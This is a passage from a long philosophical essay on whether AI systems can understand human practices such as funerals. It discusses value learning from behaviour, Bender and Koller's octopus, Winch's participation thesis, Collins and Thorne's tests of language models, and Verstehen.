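All three accounts predict the silence, the earth and the lunch. More film of Ruth would not show which one is right, because we can extend each account to cover anything else she might do. If she would stay away from a funeral in a snowstorm, we can add to one account that she values staying away in snowstorms, to another that she hates it, and to the third that she doesn't care. So all three also correctly predict what she would do if circumstances changed.

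They differ over what would be good for Ruth. A helper who believed that she values the rite would make sure there was earth by the grave, and one who believed that she hates it would find her an excuse to stay at home. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to this situation. A helper's failure is defined as how far it falls short of the best it could have done for her. The theorem implies that, whatever the helper does, some set of goals that fits Ruth's behaviour makes its failure at least half as bad as the worst possible.

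Rival accounts of behaviour can be more plausible than the one in which Ruth hates everything she does. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house, kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens, which is unlikely, though he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet calling is a sensible way to pursue either. Watching her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards would normally reveal which goal she has, but only to an observer who already assumes that she acts sensibly.

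### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they prefer the simplest, a habit philosophers call Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the razor doesn't remove the theory that Ruth gets everything wrong, though it seems as if it should. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

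For any pair that fits Ruth, applying the planner to the goals reproduces her whole policy. That instruction is short, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair is just the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is about as simple as any explanation of Ruth could be.

A sensible account has to contain more, since it must distinguish what Ruth wanted from what she did because she was tired, misinformed or embarrassed. Human error is also complicated. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals and errors would need to include many such facts.

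Armstrong and Mindermann argue for, but do not prove, the conjecture that a sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot identify what Ruth wanted. Reversing both the goals and the planner in any account that fits her behaviour gives another that fits equally well, in which she wanted the opposite of everything. The reversed account is about as simple, because an instruction to pick the lowest score is as short as an instruction to pick the highest.

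All this assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account of Ruth can be written as a single character, but they would need to know that account first.

### What an observer could be given

People often agree when they judge one another's goals, although the theorem applies to them as well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, about what others probably want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. People cannot have learned these from observation alone. Davidson's principle of charity is an assumption of this kind. Developers could give an AI system similar assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few would be enough for it to learn the rest from data.

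If this reply is right, pure observation fails for people as well as machines. If Ruth's cousins understand her only because they started with assumptions, it would be unfair to demand that an AI system manage without any. The harder problem is choosing which assumptions to supply. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An observer with American assumptions could misread an Indian funeral and never notice.

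Testimony is the other obvious remedy. Ruth can say that she threw the earth because she loved her brother. In the model, however, speaking is just another action, and if Ruth always chooses badly, she might well say the opposite of what she wants to say. Her words help only if the observer assumes that people mostly mean what they say. That assumption is modest, and nobody could learn from testimony without it. A language model also reads millions of explanations that people have given of one another's conduct, so it can learn to apply their assumptions without anyone listing them. It will then explain Ruth's behaviour roughly as her cousins would. The theorem allows this, but it implies that the cousins' explanation goes beyond the evidence of her behaviour.

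### How much ambiguity is left

Since 2017, researchers have measured what an observer can learn by making a definite assumption about how people choose. A common assumption is that people sometimes choose worse options but choose better ones more often. In the standard formula, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where Q is the action's value, including its later consequences, and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose that at funerals Ruth throws earth 95% of the time and walks past 5% of the time, which gives odds of 19 to 1. An observer who assumes that β = 1 can infer that she values throwing earth more than walking past by the natural logarithm of 19, or about 2.9. An observer who assumes that β = −1 would infer from the same odds that she prefers walking past by 2.9. The observer can rule out this second interpretation only by assuming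 that β is positive.

Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which goals remain indistinguishable under this assumption and two other standard ones. It also establishes how far real behaviour can depart from each assumption before the conclusions go wrong. Skalse and Abate do not expect anyone to eliminate either problem, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

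Real people change their minds as rewards get closer, contrary to the usual assumptions. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a value of −1, exercising −16, and the benefits afterwards 30. He divides the value of anything one step away by 2 and anything two steps away by 3. At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats going home at 0, so he joins. Once he has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so he goes home. It is unclear even to him whether he wants to exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that for people like this, behaviour generally does not provide enough information to identify the best course of action.

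Inferring preferences from behaviour can still be useful where the assumptions about what people want are safe. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The assumptions are safe here because nearly all travellers want to reach their destination and few want to sit in traffic. They are less safe at a funeral, where people do many things they would rather not do, out of duty, tact or fear of disapproval.

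Other recent methods may not recover a person's actual goals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a convention to select one set of goals from the many that fit the person's behaviour. If people do not choose in the way the method assumes, it still gives a definite answer, but not necessarily the goals they have. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for goals that would lead to the same strategic behaviour as the real ones. That may be enough for an engineer, but not for someone who wants to know why Ruth threw the earth.

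An observer may also be unsure what people believe. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far uncertainty about an agent's beliefs about the world limits predictions of its behaviour in new conditions. This uncertainty matters at a funeral, where a mourner who thinks the dead man can hear her may speak at the grave for different reasons from one who doesn't.

### The octopus on the cable

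The appeal to testimony works only if a system can understand what people write. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system that learns only by predicting text cannot do this. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate. On their account, understanding a sentence means working out the speaker's intention from the form. They claim that form alone does not contain enough information for anyone to learn to do this.

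In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics. In time it predicts one islander's replies to the other very accurately. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering in his place.

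The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it replies with something like "Cool idea, great job!", which worked before with similar messages. She may accept this, but then she is supplying all the meaning herself. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks, so it doesn't know how to answer.

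Bender and Koller's argument has been a poor guide to what systems trained on form alone would be unable to do. When they put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points out that Bender and Koller also expected such systems to be unable to do arithmetic, and that researchers have since taught small language models to add.

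Bender and Koller's octopus argument doesn't quite rule out understanding in current models, because the octopus learns only from text, while developers also train many models on pictures and on people's judgements of their answers. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with other data of that kind. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) concludes that the octopus merely lacks some crucial information, so the question becomes what a particular model's training data contain.

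Guerzhoy replies that the octopus could do science. Astronomers preferred simple theories, and that let them work out the solar system from moving lights they could not touch. The octopus could likewise look for the simplest world that would explain the messages. It feels the tides, for instance, so it might notice which words come and go with them and build up from there. This method seems right for learning about tides, and perhaps about coconuts. It is less promising for learning what the islanders want because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, with goals the simplest explanations include the degenerate ones. An octopus with only a preference for simplicity might work out the islands' geography and still be unable to tell whether the islanders liked each other.

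Others argue that patterns among words mirror patterns among things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one can map the numbers language models use for words onto the numbers vision models use for images, closely enough to find the right picture from the text. On this view, the octopus has something like a map of the islands without a "you are here" mark. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the octopus example is most persuasive to people who assume that only causal or informational contact with the world can give words their content. Structure leaves some mistakes undetected, such as confusing left and right, which matters in the many places where people care which hand one offers. An octopus that had the two reversed could read any number of sentences about hearts, handshakes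 and driving in Britain without discovering the mistake.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes a stronger version of Bender and Koller's octopus, one the islanders never detect. Its messages make sense to them in every situation, but on this view the messages still have no meaning of their own, much as in Searle's Chinese room. No test of behaviour could then settle the matter. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that Bender and Koller's definition already rules out understanding in systems that handle only forms. Anyone who defines understanding differently can accept the whole story and still say that the undetected octopus understands.

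Ritual is an odd case for this argument. Bender and Koller think that the octopus manages small talk because such messages have a mainly social function and need not refer to anything. Greetings, congratulations and condolences are mostly like this. If the islander's father died, the octopus could say it was sorry for her loss, at the right moment and in the right words. Many people who write those words on a card are also following a pattern, and the card still counts as a condolence. But the islander would assume that someone meant to console her, and if she learned about the octopus, she might feel that nobody had.

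### Goals and what an act counts as

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about goals, and the social meaning of an act often doesn't depend on the goals of the person who performs it. A groom who says his vows only to please his mother is still married. Ruth's handful of earth counts as a farewell whether she values it, hates it or feels nothing, because the people around the grave take it as one. An observer who couldn't tell which of these attitudes she held might still know what she had done. The theorem does apply directly to winks, because whether the boy is signalling to his accomplice or making fun of a friend depends on what he is trying to do.

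Even at the funeral, the observer has to consider people's goals, because it learns what counts as proper from the other mourners' reactions. An aunt's frown at a laughing child is a rebuke only if she wants the child to stop. If everyone at the grave wanted the reverse of what they seemed to want, the frown would be encouragement. The assumption that most people mostly act to get what they want rules out this reversal for all the mourners at once, and it is hard to see why an AI system could not have it. But the assumption doesn't explain why this family throws earth while another throws flowers.

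One of the degenerate accounts, on which Ruth simply values the acts she performs, is also less absurd for rituals than for poker. Saying that Alice called Bob's bet because she values calling bets explains nothing. But many people who throw earth on a coffin would say they do it because it is what one does, and they would not accept a more efficient substitute. For them, this kind of account is close to the truth.

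That account fails to explain mistakes. If Ruth always does exactly what she wants, she cannot make one. On this view, if she dropped her car keys into the grave along with the earth, the keys would be part of her farewell. Her cousins would know at once that it was an accident, because they assume that people want to keep their car keys.

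## The view that only participants understand

Ruth's cousins know that the dropped car keys are a mistake because they know how a burial in their family should go. The British philosopher Peter Winch based his account of social life on this sort of knowledge in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) and a 1964 article about magic. He argued that nobody can identify what people are doing without knowing the rules they follow, and that knowing those rules requires taking part in their lives, at least in imagination. If he was right, an AI system that had only watched the funeral would lack something it could not get from watching more film.

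### Rules and mistakes

Unlike the particles a physicist studies, people have ideas about what they are doing, and Winch held that these ideas help to make an act the act it is. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog, in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, illustrate this with the family. A brother and sister who don't know they are related are not a family in the social sense. They would have to recognise each other as siblings and have some notion of what siblings owe each other. These notions vary. In the Trobriand Islands, the head of the household is the mother's brother, so an observer with a perfect family tree could still misidentify him.

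Winch made the same point about voting thirteen years before Taylor. For Winch, having the ideas that such acts require means being able to follow rules, though not necessarily rules that anyone could state. Pettit (2000) explains in *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science* that the test for rule-following is whether it makes sense to distinguish a right way of doing the thing from a wrong one. A mourner who stands still during the prayers is following a rule even if she has never thought about it, because her cousins would notice if she walked away. Ryle distinguished winks from twitches in much the same way.

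Winch thought that mistakes require other people. If Ruth alone decided what counted as a proper farewell, whatever she did would be proper. A standard needs an "external check", which other people provide by objecting. Knowing a rule therefore means being able to make mistakes by standards one did not set.

Pettit thinks Winch reached this conclusion too quickly. A castaway might notice that she judges badly when tired and use her rested judgements to correct her tired ones, so a rule for one person is at least conceivable. Pettit agrees that among humans, other people do in fact provide this check. But that doesn't settle how a machine would have to come to follow rules.

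The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre objected that there is no right or wrong way to do many of the things people do on purpose, such as strolling along a beach. *Winch on Following a Rule* repeats this objection and adds that someone can trace the course of migrating birds on a map even though the birds were not following one. An observer can likewise extract a rule from people's behaviour that none of them was following. Winch later conceded that some meaningful behaviour is only analogous to following a rule. Neither objection is very strong in the case of rituals, because people are usually quick to point out when someone has done one wrong.

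### Forms of life

A rule does not specify how to apply it. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to count in twos and does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil thinks he has been going on in the same way. His answers fit the rule "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". The teacher could give him another rule about how to apply the first, but he could misapply that one too. Winch drew the same lesson from a story by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise accepts "if p, then q" and "p", but won't conclude "q" until Achilles adds the premise that "q" follows from them. The tortoise then wants a further premise, and so on without end.

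Most people never get stuck like this, and after some training they go on as others do. Wittgenstein used the term "form of life", which he never defined, for the shared activities and reactions that make this agreement possible. People who share a form of life find the same next step obvious, and they can correct a child without a theory of what the child got wrong. On this view, someone who learned every stated rule of mourning would still lack what mourners rely on when the rules don't cover a case.

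Winch argued in 1958 that understanding Chinese is not the same as having "a firm grasp of the statistical probabilities for the occurrence of the various words". A man could have that grasp, he said, without knowing that he was dealing with a language. His argument could also apply to language models. Durt, Fuchs and Froese (2023), who discuss actual models in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, take the milder position that statistical patterns in text capture some but not all of what words mean.

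Winch contrasted a table of frequencies with the ability to speak Chinese. He did not consider a system that learns the statistics and can then hold a conversation. *Meaning is use*, a forum post, argues from Wittgenstein's account of meaning that such a system understands. It admits Wittgenstein himself would have disagreed, because he thought language was inseparable from the human form of life.

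### Oracles and wedding rings

Winch's 1964 article dealt with a harder case, the magic of the Azande in central Africa. *Witchcraft* (1935), by the anthropologist Evans-Pritchard, drew on the twenty months he spent among them. His *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events* begins by stating that witches, as the Azande conceive them, clearly cannot exist. It then explains what the idea of witchcraft does for people who believe in it. His best-known example is an old granary that collapses on the people sitting in its shade. The Azande know that termites ate the supports. They use witchcraft to explain why the granary fell when those particular people were under it.

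The Azande consult oracles to find out who is responsible. In one procedure, they give poison to a chicken and take its death or survival as the answer. Evans-Pritchard wondered why such intelligent people didn't see that this couldn't work, and concluded that they could use their beliefs to explain away every failure. Winch thought Evans-Pritchard had asked the wrong question. *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality* (Sharrock, 2009) explains that, in Evans-Pritchard's own descriptions, the Azande don't treat the oracle's answers as predictions to test. If Winch is right, Evans-Pritchard mistook a ritual for a poor experiment, which is the opposite of what Miner's narrator did in taking a technique for a ritual.

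Winch suggested that Zande rites express an attitude to misfortune. Crops fail and people die whatever anyone does, and the rites give people a way to deal with the resentments that follow and carry on living together. Sharrock thinks Zande magic is more like praying for God's help, or valuing a wedding ring for more than its gold, than like laboratory science.

Winch therefore thought that outsiders could come to understand foreign practices. Lukes, in *Synopsis of Winch*, quotes Winch's advice that we should "extend our concept of intelligibility" to make room for them. Winch thought this was possible because every human society has to make some sense of birth, death and sexual relations. Evans-Pritchard already shared these concerns with the Azande when he arrived. An AI system has no parents or sex life, and it isn't clear that anything that could happen to it resembles dying. By Winch's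 argument, it would probably start much further from understanding human practices than Evans-Pritchard did from understanding the Azande.

### Taking part in imagination

Winch concluded that to understand people who follow rules, one must take the position, at least in imagination, of someone who shares their form of life and accepts their ways of settling who is right. Pettit calls this the participation thesis. On this view, a sociologist of religion has to use the worshippers' criteria for what counts as a prayer rather than his own. Winch compared the sociologist's relation to the worshippers with a scientist's relation to her colleagues.

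The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas set a similar condition in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), arguing that an interpreter must be at least a virtual participant. The interpreter doesn't have to join in the practice but must understand people's reasons, and Habermas thought nobody can do that without forming some view of whether the reasons are good. A mourner might say that she covered the mirrors so that her father's soul would not get trapped in them. An observer who writes this down and predicts that she will do it again has learned a fact about her. To understand what she said as a reason, he must see how it would justify covering the mirrors and whether it would also apply to a dark window. He is then reasoning about the practice as her relatives would, even if he thinks the belief is false.

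A silent camera cannot meet this condition, but a chatbot might, since it can discuss whether the mourner should cover the window too. Habermas also expected participants to stand by what they say and defend it when challenged. It is harder to tell whether a chatbot does that or just produces the next suitable reply.

The American philosopher John Haugeland held that understanding also requires caring. He wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". On his account, people can follow even simple stories because they care who they are and how their own lives are going. A reader who had never had anything to lose would not see why a character is ashamed of what he did. In later work Haugeland applied the idea to chess. A real player insists on the rules. If her opponent moves a rook diagonally, she objects, because otherwise there is no game.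 A program can detect the illegal move, but it makes no difference to the program whether anyone plays properly.

Developers can easily make a program refuse to continue after an illegal move, so Haugeland needs to say what caring adds to refusing. If caring adds a feeling, his position depends on the claim that understanding requires feeling. If caring means upholding a standard over time, even when that requires sacrifice, it is a pattern of conduct that a machine could in principle show.

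### Salutes and greetings

The sociologist Harry Collins has tried to specify what people learn from one another by taking part in a group. He spent 45 years studying the physicists who detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. His central idea is socialisation, in which newcomers absorb what a group knows by spending time with its members, mostly in conversation.

Some of what participants absorb could be written down but hasn't been yet. Collins's example is an early type of laser. Scientists who worked from circuit diagrams naturally put one heavy component on the bench, and their lasers failed. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group copied how it mounted the component, upside down above the electrode. This kept a connecting wire short, which the laser needed, but the scientists could succeed without knowing why. Physicists later worked out the reason and published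 it, so a reader can learn it now.

Collins contrasts this with *collective tacit knowledge*, which a group shares and keeps changing. Knowing how long people may go on telling jokes at a wake is a plausible example. Nobody could write a permanent rule for this, because the answer depends on who has died, who is listening and what the group has recently come to find tasteless.

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) distinguishes two types of action. A soldier can salute again by repeating the same movement, but a greeting has to change with the setting. The same greeting in the wrong place may strike people as a joke, or as hostile, mad or foreign. A man is being polite if he asks a colleague how she is when they meet at nine o'clock, but if he repeats the question in the same words each time they pass in the corridor that day, she will start to worry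 about him. A machine could learn to salute from film, but to greet people it must know which differences between settings matter to them.

Many rituals seem to have a fixed form, as salutes do. Ruth's handful of earth is thrown in much the same way at every burial in her family, and a robot could copy it. Deciding whether an estranged son should throw earth is more like deciding how to greet him. The distinction between salutes and greetings also depends on how much of the scene one includes, since a soldier who salutes his daughter at breakfast has made a mistake even if he performs the salute perfectly.

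Language models are good at greetings, at least in writing. They address a bereaved stranger differently from an old friend, although nobody gave them a list of rules. Collins and Thorne acknowledge how capable these systems are and say that neural networks have come much closer than earlier AI to becoming embedded in human societies. They expect the models to have trouble with things people have talked about but not yet written about.

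### The fringe paper and the goat

Their main example comes from physics. Collins sent a small group of gravitational wave physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard method of detecting the waves. One of them remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but they all chose to ignore the paper. Collins listed eight reasons for this, seven of them from the physicists' replies. For instance, they had never heard of the author or the journal, and the journal's authors mostly cited one another. The paper also looked like a typical attack on relativity, and physicists had long since stopped taking such attacks seriously.

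Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements by talking in small groups of experts, which no language model attends. This convincingly explains how the physicists decided, but it is not evidence that a model would have been fooled, because Collins and Thorne do not report giving the paper to one. Some of the physicists' reasons also leave written traces that a model could check, such as how often a journal's authors cite one another. Collins and Thorne reply that nobody could say where to set the limit, and that a purely statistical filter would reject every radical new idea along with the crank papers.

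They did run a test on a puzzle, the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. She should accept, because her first choice still has a 1/3 chance of being right, which leaves a 2/3 chance that the car is in the remaining box. In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version with glass doors, and it still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right.

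In April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave 20 models a new version of the Monty Hall problem, in which the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 answers were to switch boxes, and several mentioned the apocalypse only as something that did not change the logic. The researchers also explained the original puzzle to some people and then asked them the new question. They received 14 replies and discarded four, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the original solution. In the ten remaining replies, everyone considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. One person wanted to switch to the open box, which held a visible goat. Between the two closed boxes, a survivor who wants a goat should keep the first, which has a 2/3 chance of holding one.

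The gap is striking, but the comparison was slightly uneven. The people had just heard the standard solution, which may have hinted that the new detail mattered, while the models got only the new question. The people who gave the two unexplained replies may not have thought of the goat either. The models may also have been able to judge what a goat is worth after an apocalypse, but had learned to treat the story in a puzzle as irrelevant. Asking them directly which prize a survivor would want would have tested this.

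Collins and Thorne expected models to handle the question differently within a year or two, once people had discussed it in print, or sooner if developers added the answer by hand. They would not count this as better reasoning, because on their account the models would only be absorbing what humans had written. This makes the theory hard to refute with published puzzles, so researchers would need new, unpublished ones for each generation of models. One of Collins's own trials already fits the theory badly. He told ChatGPT that the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes, and it handled this version perfectly. The paper admits that this success is puzzling.

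Their broader claim, that models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions, is too strong, because models have solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved in writing. Collins and Thorne do make an exception for fields with settled rules and procedures, where they expect machines to contribute new knowledge. Unlike jokes at a wake, mathematics is arguably such a field.

### Values and gifts

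Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, makes a related argument about values. She criticises AI developers for assuming that they can infer what people value from what they do, as if values were properties to be extracted. In her view, values arise in shared practice and keep changing there. One example, which she takes from the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, is the gift. If a man's neighbour brings him a cake and he immediately gives her another of equal value, he has turned her present into a trade. The delay before he returns the favour is part of what makes it a gift, and a record of who gave what to whom would not show this.

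However, an observer who noted the dates would find that return gifts usually come later, and that people who repay on the spot cause offence. The example therefore counts against a crude summary of behaviour more than against observation. Outsiders can also know things that arose among participants. Scholars who never met a Roman know Latin grammar well, though it arose among Roman speakers.

Schmer-Galunder is more persuasive about change and authority. A model trained on old records learns what people expressed under conditions that may no longer exist, while members of a group notice when a custom begins to seem dated. She also wants communities to have more say over how AI systems interpret them. This fits Winch's argument that a group's own members determine what counts as a mistake.

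Her comparison of chatbots with cargo cults is less helpful to that argument. After the Second World War, some Melanesian islanders built bamboo control towers and carved wooden headphones to bring back the American planes that had delivered goods. Schmer-Galunder argues that a chatbot that says "I love you" likewise copies an outward form without what produces it. But the comparison treats the islanders' rites as failed technology, as Evans-Pritchard treated the oracle. Winch would have asked what else the rites did for the people who performed them.

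### Outsiders who understand

Evans-Pritchard never became a Zande or believed in witches, but he did take part in Zande practices to some extent. In his 1937 book he reported that he kept a supply of the oracle's poison, ran his household by its verdicts and found this as satisfactory as any other way of managing his affairs. Someone who holds that understanding requires participation can therefore cite him as a supporting case.

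Winch himself is a harder case for the view that only participants understand. Sharrock points out that Winch had no first-hand experience of Zande life and relied on the facts in Evans-Pritchard's book. If Winch was right about the oracle, he understood it from testimony alone, and better than Evans-Pritchard, who had lived with it. Historians do something similar when they explain Roman funerals without having attended one.

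Defenders of the participation view have a good answer. Winch had spent his life among people who pray, wear rings and bury their dead, and he recognised the oracle as something of that kind. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog similarly describe historical understanding as a systematic use of historians' everyday understanding of human action. But this answer weakens the view, because it no longer requires participation in the practice itself, only in enough of human life to make sense of it. Nobody has said how much is enough, and Collins, who has also tested people who know a practice only through talk, has a high standard. He thought that even after his decades among the physicists he could not fully match their judgement of fringe papers, because he had never served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole.

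Many members could not say why they throw earth on a coffin. Winch would not have seen this as a problem, because he thought members show that they know the rule by getting it right and by noticing when someone else gets it wrong. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up the idea that participants are better at every part of understanding. An outsider may explain the rite better, while members remain better at spotting mistakes. Members also sometimes disagree about what the rule is. If Ruth's cousins argue over whether flowers can replace earth, an observer may predict who will win, but only the cousins can settle the question.

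### Does conversation count as participation?

Language models now talk with people, who correct them. Raters mark down a clumsy message of condolence during training, and users complain about one afterwards. This looks like the external check Winch requires, because the model can go wrong by standards it did not set, other people object, and its answers change.

Collins and Thorne would reply that socialisation needs structure. A child learns from a family, then a school, then perhaps a trade, and at each stage particular people correct her by their group's standards. A model is corrected by a large mixture of strangers. If one rater likes a joke in a letter of condolence and another finds it offensive, the model may learn a compromise that neither rater's family would use. Collins and Thorne do not regard this as a permanent barrier. They can imagine placing a model in a community of physicists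 to learn from their talk, much as Collins did, and they would like to use such systems for experiments on socialisation that would be unethical on people.

Haugeland's followers would object that correction does not matter to the model. A guest who says the wrong thing at a funeral may lie awake over it, and the family may not invite him again. As far as anyone can tell, a model loses nothing it cares about when it is corrected. This difference is real, but the guest's distress may not be what teaches him the rule. He might have learned it just as well if a friend had quietly told him. If so, having a stake matters more to whether someone belongs to the group, and perhaps to how hard he tries, than to whether he knows what he did wrong.

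Participants also resist correction when they think they are right, and they correct others. A chatbot that gives way whenever a user complains is following the user's wishes rather than the group's rule. It would be behaving more like a member of the family if it told a user, politely and accurately, that his aunt would take a joke badly.

An AI system that converses therefore seems to be taking part in conversation, and people do many other things partly by conversing, such as consoling one another or planning a burial. If Ruth's family let an AI system draw up the order of service, it could choose the wrong hymn, learn of the mistake from her aunt and do better at the next funeral. Winch's argument gives no clear reason to deny that the system would be learning the family's rules. It would be up to the family to decide whether the system should also have a say in the dispute about the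 flowers.

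## The view that understanding requires feeling

An AI system that learned to choose the right hymns for Ruth's family might still not know what it is like to lose a brother. Some philosophers and theologians would say that it therefore did not understand the funeral. People hold funerals because they grieve, worship partly because they feel awe, and play games for fun. On this view, a being that could not feel grief, awe or enjoyment might know a lot about these practices but would not understand them.

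People defend the view in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some treat feeling as a means to understanding and expect a system without it to eventually choose a badly wrong hymn for a funeral, which researchers can test. Others treat feeling as part of understanding, so the system would lack that part even if it never chose wrongly, and no record of its choices could refute this claim. Either way, the view is more plausible if it requires only the capacity to feel. A child who has never known anyone who died can start to understand a funeral because he has missed his mother for an afternoon.

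### Verstehen and re-enactment

The idea that understanding people requires something special is about three centuries old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding begins its history of the idea with Giambattista Vico, who thought people have special insight into whatever other people have made, including their actions. Johann Gottfried Herder later held that a scholar must feel his way into a foreign culture, by which he meant working slowly through old texts rather than entering someone's mind by mystical means.

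The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) contrasted explaining nature with understanding people. He called the second *Verstehen*, the ordinary German word for understanding. He thought that history and related subjects deal with lived experience, which includes emotions and acts of will as well as beliefs. In his view, understanding an episode in someone's life requires seeing how it serves what she thinks makes life worth living. A list of Ruth's beliefs about burial would leave out most of what Dilthey would have wanted to know, such as what her brother had meant to her.

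In England, R. G. Collingwood argued that historians should look "not at, but through" events to find the thought within them, a method he called re-enactment. One of his examples in *The Idea of History* (1946) is a historian reading an emperor's edict. Besides knowing what the words mean, the historian has to picture the situation the emperor faced, consider the possible ways of dealing with it, and see the reasons for choosing this one. He then goes through the emperor's decision for himself, much as a reader who follows a proof by Euclid thinks what Euclid thought.

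Collingwood, one of the main figures in this tradition, did not believe that historians could re-enact feelings in this way. He wrote that nobody will ever know how the flowers smelled in the garden of Epicurus, but he thought that anyone who can follow Epicurus's arguments can think them again. A machine might meet Collingwood's condition for understanding by reasoning well, but Dilthey's would be harder to meet because it includes emotion.

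Critics attacked the whole approach from several sides. Positivists, who wanted the social sciences to work like physics, pointed out that people easily project their own concerns onto others, and that reliving an experience does not explain it. A widow may live through a funeral and be unable to say why the family does it that way. Critical theorists argued that people are often unaware of what matters, such as the economic conditions that shape their choices. Hans-Georg Gadamer thought that no one can leave their own outlook behind, and that an interpreter can at best let it merge with the other person's.

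Defenders can accept much of this. They claim that a psychologist might know exactly how Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, hopes and fears depended on one another and still not know what it was like to see the world as he did. That seems right, but the psychologist might also explain Lincoln's decisions better than someone with a vivid sense of being Lincoln, so it isn't obvious which of them understands him.

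### Thinking along with someone

Jane Heal, a Cambridge philosopher, gave the idea of re-enactment a more exact form as part of a dispute about how people work out what others will think. According to the "theory theory", they apply a largely unstated theory of how minds work. Simulationists hold that they simulate the other person's thinking in their own minds. Heal's *Understanding Other Minds from the Inside* (2000) connects the simulationist answer with the common idea that one can understand a person "from the inside".

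Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, warns that a popular version of simulation is no real alternative to theory theory. Suppose a man could unhook his heart, feed it pretend inputs and find that it beats 120 times a minute after three flights of stairs. He could use it to predict other people's heart rates, but it would then be working as a store of information about hearts, which is in effect a theory of them. The same would be true if someone unhooked a mind and ran it on pretend beliefs.

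In Heal's own version, we think about someone's thought by extending our ability to think about its subject. The mourner covers mirrors so that they won't trap her father's soul. To predict what she will do about a dark window, we have to think about windows, reflections and souls, and work out what follows. Nobody has a separate stock of knowledge about beliefs about mirrors. Heal's main reason for this view is that what follows from a belief depends on background knowledge in endless ways. Nobody has managed to write a theory of which background facts matter, yet theory theorists have to suppose that small children already know one.

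Heal limits this claim to how ordinary people understand one another. She is sympathetic to the stronger idea that no future science could do without such rethinking, but does not claim to have shown it. Nichols and Stich, replying in *Rethinking Co-Cognition*, prefer to leave the whole question to experiments on how the mind works.

A language model might well meet Heal's condition. If it works out the mourner's view of the window by drawing on what it would use to answer a question about reflections, it is thinking along with her in roughly Heal's sense. Heal's argument also applies much better to thoughts than to feelings, because a thought can follow from other thoughts, while a pang of grief does not follow from premises. It is possible to reason from someone's fear without being afraid. For example, a man who knows that his friend is terrified of dogs can work out which side of the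 road she will walk on.

### Seeing the point of it

In a 2016 paper on how understanding people differs from understanding nature, the American philosopher Stephen Grimm argues that rethinking someone's reasons can still leave out something important. *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves* (Morales-Carbonell, 2021) sets out and criticises his argument. Grimm accepts that people can understand one another partly in the way they understand a pair of scissors, by grasping how the parts depend on one another and so seeing what would happen if one of them changed. With people, the parts may be beliefs and desires, and the network may extend across a whole community.

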